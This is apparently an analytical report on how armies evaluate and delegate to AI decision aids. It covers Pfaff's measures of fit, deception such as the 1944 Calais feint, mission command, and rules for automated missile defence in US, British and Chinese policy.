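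The first of these arguments goes too far. A single failed forecast proves little, but a large number of forecasts can be scored together. If an aid gives each of 100 troop movements a 70 per cent chance of being an attack, about 70 should turn out to be attacks. However, wars supply few comparable cases. If an aid has classified nine out of ten movements correctly, a standard statistical calculation puts its true accuracy anywhere from 56 per cent to almost 100. With 900 correct out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88 and 92 per cent. Both calculations assume that the enemy will keep behaving as before, but an enemy planning a feint has good reason to change. Exercises against an opposing team could supply more cases, but the real enemy could still behave differently.

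### Measures of fit

Pfaff proposes assessing how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its environment. He compares the arrangement to a mosquito, which has far less cognitive ability than a person but can sense what it needs to survive. His 13 measures fall into three groups.

| Type of fit | What Pfaff would assess | Example from the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Accuracy at the right level of detail; use of power and exposure to enemy sensors; flexibility; detection of anomalies; display of uncertainty; intelligibility | Whether the screen shows the odd spacing and how old the sighting is |
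| Inferential | Plausibility; coherence; fit with the current situation; value as a guide to action | How well "feint" and "guarding a battery" each explain the evidence |
| Adaptive | Quality of the resulting decisions; response to feedback; ability to reconsider plans and goals | Whether the assessment changes when an expected radar signal never comes |

Pfaff suggests measuring anomaly detection with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of real anomalies that the model finds. Suppose an exercise contains 40 planted anomalies, and the model raises 50 alerts, of which 30 are correct. Its precision is 60 per cent and its recall is 75 per cent, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. The formula gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed ambush may be far worse than a false alarm.

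The inferential measures depend more on people. The staff lists the competing explanations, including the null hypothesis that nothing unusual is happening, and weights the evidence by importance. It then scores how far each explanation accounts for, leaves out or contradicts that evidence. An explanation also has to be consistent with itself and with what is known about the wider campaign. Finally, the staff judges whether the explanation is strong enough to meet the commander's threshold for acting. After the operation, everyone scores all the measures again, and over many operations the trend should show whether the arrangement is improving.

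This is a useful checklist, but Pfaff sets no passing scores and does not test the measures on a real system. Deception is a serious problem for the inferential measures. In 1944 the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy equipment to persuade Germany that they would land near Calais. After the landings in Normandy, German commanders kept strong forces around Calais for weeks in case Normandy was a diversion. Their explanation was plausible, coherent and consistent with the geography, since Calais is at the shortest crossing. It would have scored well because the Allies had designed the evidence to support it. The adaptive measures would have helped more, since every week without a second landing should have counted against the explanation.

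Pfaff also wants systems to have "cognitive resonance", a term he takes from Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz for how closely a system's recommendations match the user's preferences and expectations. This could reinforce a commander's mistakes. For the Israeli intelligence chief who misjudged Egypt in 1973, a system with high cognitive resonance would have been one that agreed with him.

Past results count again in the last group of measures, because the quality of a decision includes whether it matched the facts and achieved its aim. This fits Pfaff's description of his framework as a complement to reliability. He recommends that designers identify the points where a person has to intervene, particularly when the evidence is uncertain and the strategic stakes are high. He does not propose letting a high score replace the commander.

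### Delegating to a machine as to a subordinate

Armies already delegate decisions through mission command, in which subordinates decide how to fulfil the commander's intent. A commander might delegate to software in the same way, by typing in the intent and letting the software choose how to fulfil it.

The comparison works up to a point, since commanders cannot see all of a subordinate's reasoning either. Pfaff gives the example of Ulysses Grant, who left his supply lines behind in the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. His subordinate William Sherman had no independent way to estimate whether this would succeed, but the move worked. Good commanders also give more freedom to people who have earned it and remain accountable for the result, as they would with a machine.

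One weakness in the analogy is that a commander and a language model have not trained together. A captain and a colonel have studied the same doctrine and exercised together, so a phrase like "secure the valley" means roughly the same to both, and the colonel knows the captain's usual mistakes. A language model may have been trained on more doctrine than either of them has read, but the colonel does not have years of experience working with it, and a supplier can replace it with a new version overnight. Even a single version may interpret the same intent differently from one day to the next. The models in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues often gave different answers to a repeated question.

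A captain who doesn't understand "secure" can also ask what it means, and must refuse an order that is clearly illegal. Developers can train language models to ask for clarification or refuse. American weapons are required to stop or ask for input when they cannot stay within their limits, which is a simple form of this, but the requirement covers only limits that somebody thought to set. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum of June 2026 also tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. This gives suppliers a reason to build models that object less.

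Accountability is the hardest part to transfer to a machine. Captains are more careful because they know the army can dismiss or court-martial them for recklessness, but it cannot punish software. The responsibility that a subordinate would have shared therefore falls on the commander, or on developers and officials who are much harder to identify. Pfaff describes the resulting dilemma. If the army holds commanders responsible for what they should have known, they may avoid systems they cannot fully understand, including good ones. If it holds them responsible only for what they could have known, they can blame their own failures on an opaque machine.

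Commanders rely on intent when they cannot foresee what a subordinate will face, so a trusted officer gets the most freedom when the situation is most ambiguous. Most proposals for machines instead allow the most freedom when someone can specify the task exactly.

### Missile defence and conditions set in advance

The best argument for wider delegation is that some attacks happen too fast for a person to approve each response. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 95 seconds, and one flying at 800 metres per second covers it in 35 seconds. If, for illustration, an officer needs ten seconds to confirm each target, then in a salvo of twelve the officer can confirm only nine of the slower missiles, or three of the faster ones, before they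 arrive. The USS Stark, hit by two missiles in 1987, carried a Phalanx gun that could fire at incoming missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby.

People can decide in advance when a weapon may fire. Before entering dangerous waters, a captain could allow automatic fire only at objects flying below 100 metres, very fast and straight towards the ship. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down was flying far too high to meet the altitude condition.

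Such conditions also make the judgement easier. Few objects that meet them will be carrying people, so a wrong shot will usually waste only ammunition, while failing to fire at a missile could sink the ship. If failing to fire at a missile is 100 times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold formula from the air-defence case gives 1 / (1 + 100), so the ship should fire at anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a missile. A fairly crude classifier can meet that standard.

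The Department of Defense accepts this reasoning. It exempts defences from senior review if they protect crewed ships or occupied bases from sudden or very large attacks, fire at equipment rather than people, and allow an operator to intervene. But an operator with 35 seconds may have time to do little more than stop the system before the next salvo. People therefore exercise most of their judgement when they set the conditions for firing, and these can be wrong. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system classified it as an anti-radar missile.

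A short deadline alone does not justify automation. Petrov also had only minutes, but an automatic nuclear response to the false alarm he received could have killed millions of people, and no one could have reversed it.

### An incoming missile and a possible feint

The rules and proposals can be compared on two decisions: whether to intercept an incoming missile, and whether a troop movement is a feint.

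| Rule or proposal | Intercepting a missile | Judging a feint |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Machine may fire under supervision | Not covered |
| British policy | Machine may fire if people supervise it or set its limits | General rules on AI apply |
| Chinese papers | Acceptable if people can suspend the system | Only broad principles apply |
| CSET's criteria | Suitable: clear task, test data, trained crew | Doubtful: open-ended task, few past cases |
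| Pfaff's measures | Tests of reliability do most of the work | Machine helps to explain, person decides |
| Mission command | No time to interpret intent, so the machine needs exact rules | A normal task for a trusted officer |
| Conditions set in advance | Work well if they exclude most crewed aircraft | Work only as triggers for action |

Nearly all of these rules and proposals let a machine fire at an incoming missile. They disagree mainly about what the operator must be able to do. Under the British policy, setting limits beforehand can be enough. China requires that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which is hard to meet in the last seconds before an interception unless switching off the whole system counts.

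The rules and proposals differ much more on the feint. Neither the American directive nor the Chinese demand for human control would stop a general from accepting a program's reading of the enemy without question, as long as any weapons used afterwards followed the rules. CSET's criteria count against such a program because nobody can list in advance everything an enemy might be trying to do. Pfaff accepts that difficulty but wants machines to help with such problems because that is where commanders most need new explanations.

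A narrower task for the software might satisfy both. The staff could ask it for explanations that they have missed and for evidence that would distinguish between the explanations, then judge the answers themselves. The commander could also decide in advance to move the reserves if bridging equipment appears at the river, whichever explanation of the troop movement seems best at the time. Deciding in advance saves time if the attack is real, but an enemy who learns of the trigger can draw the reserves away by driving a few bridging trucks to the river.
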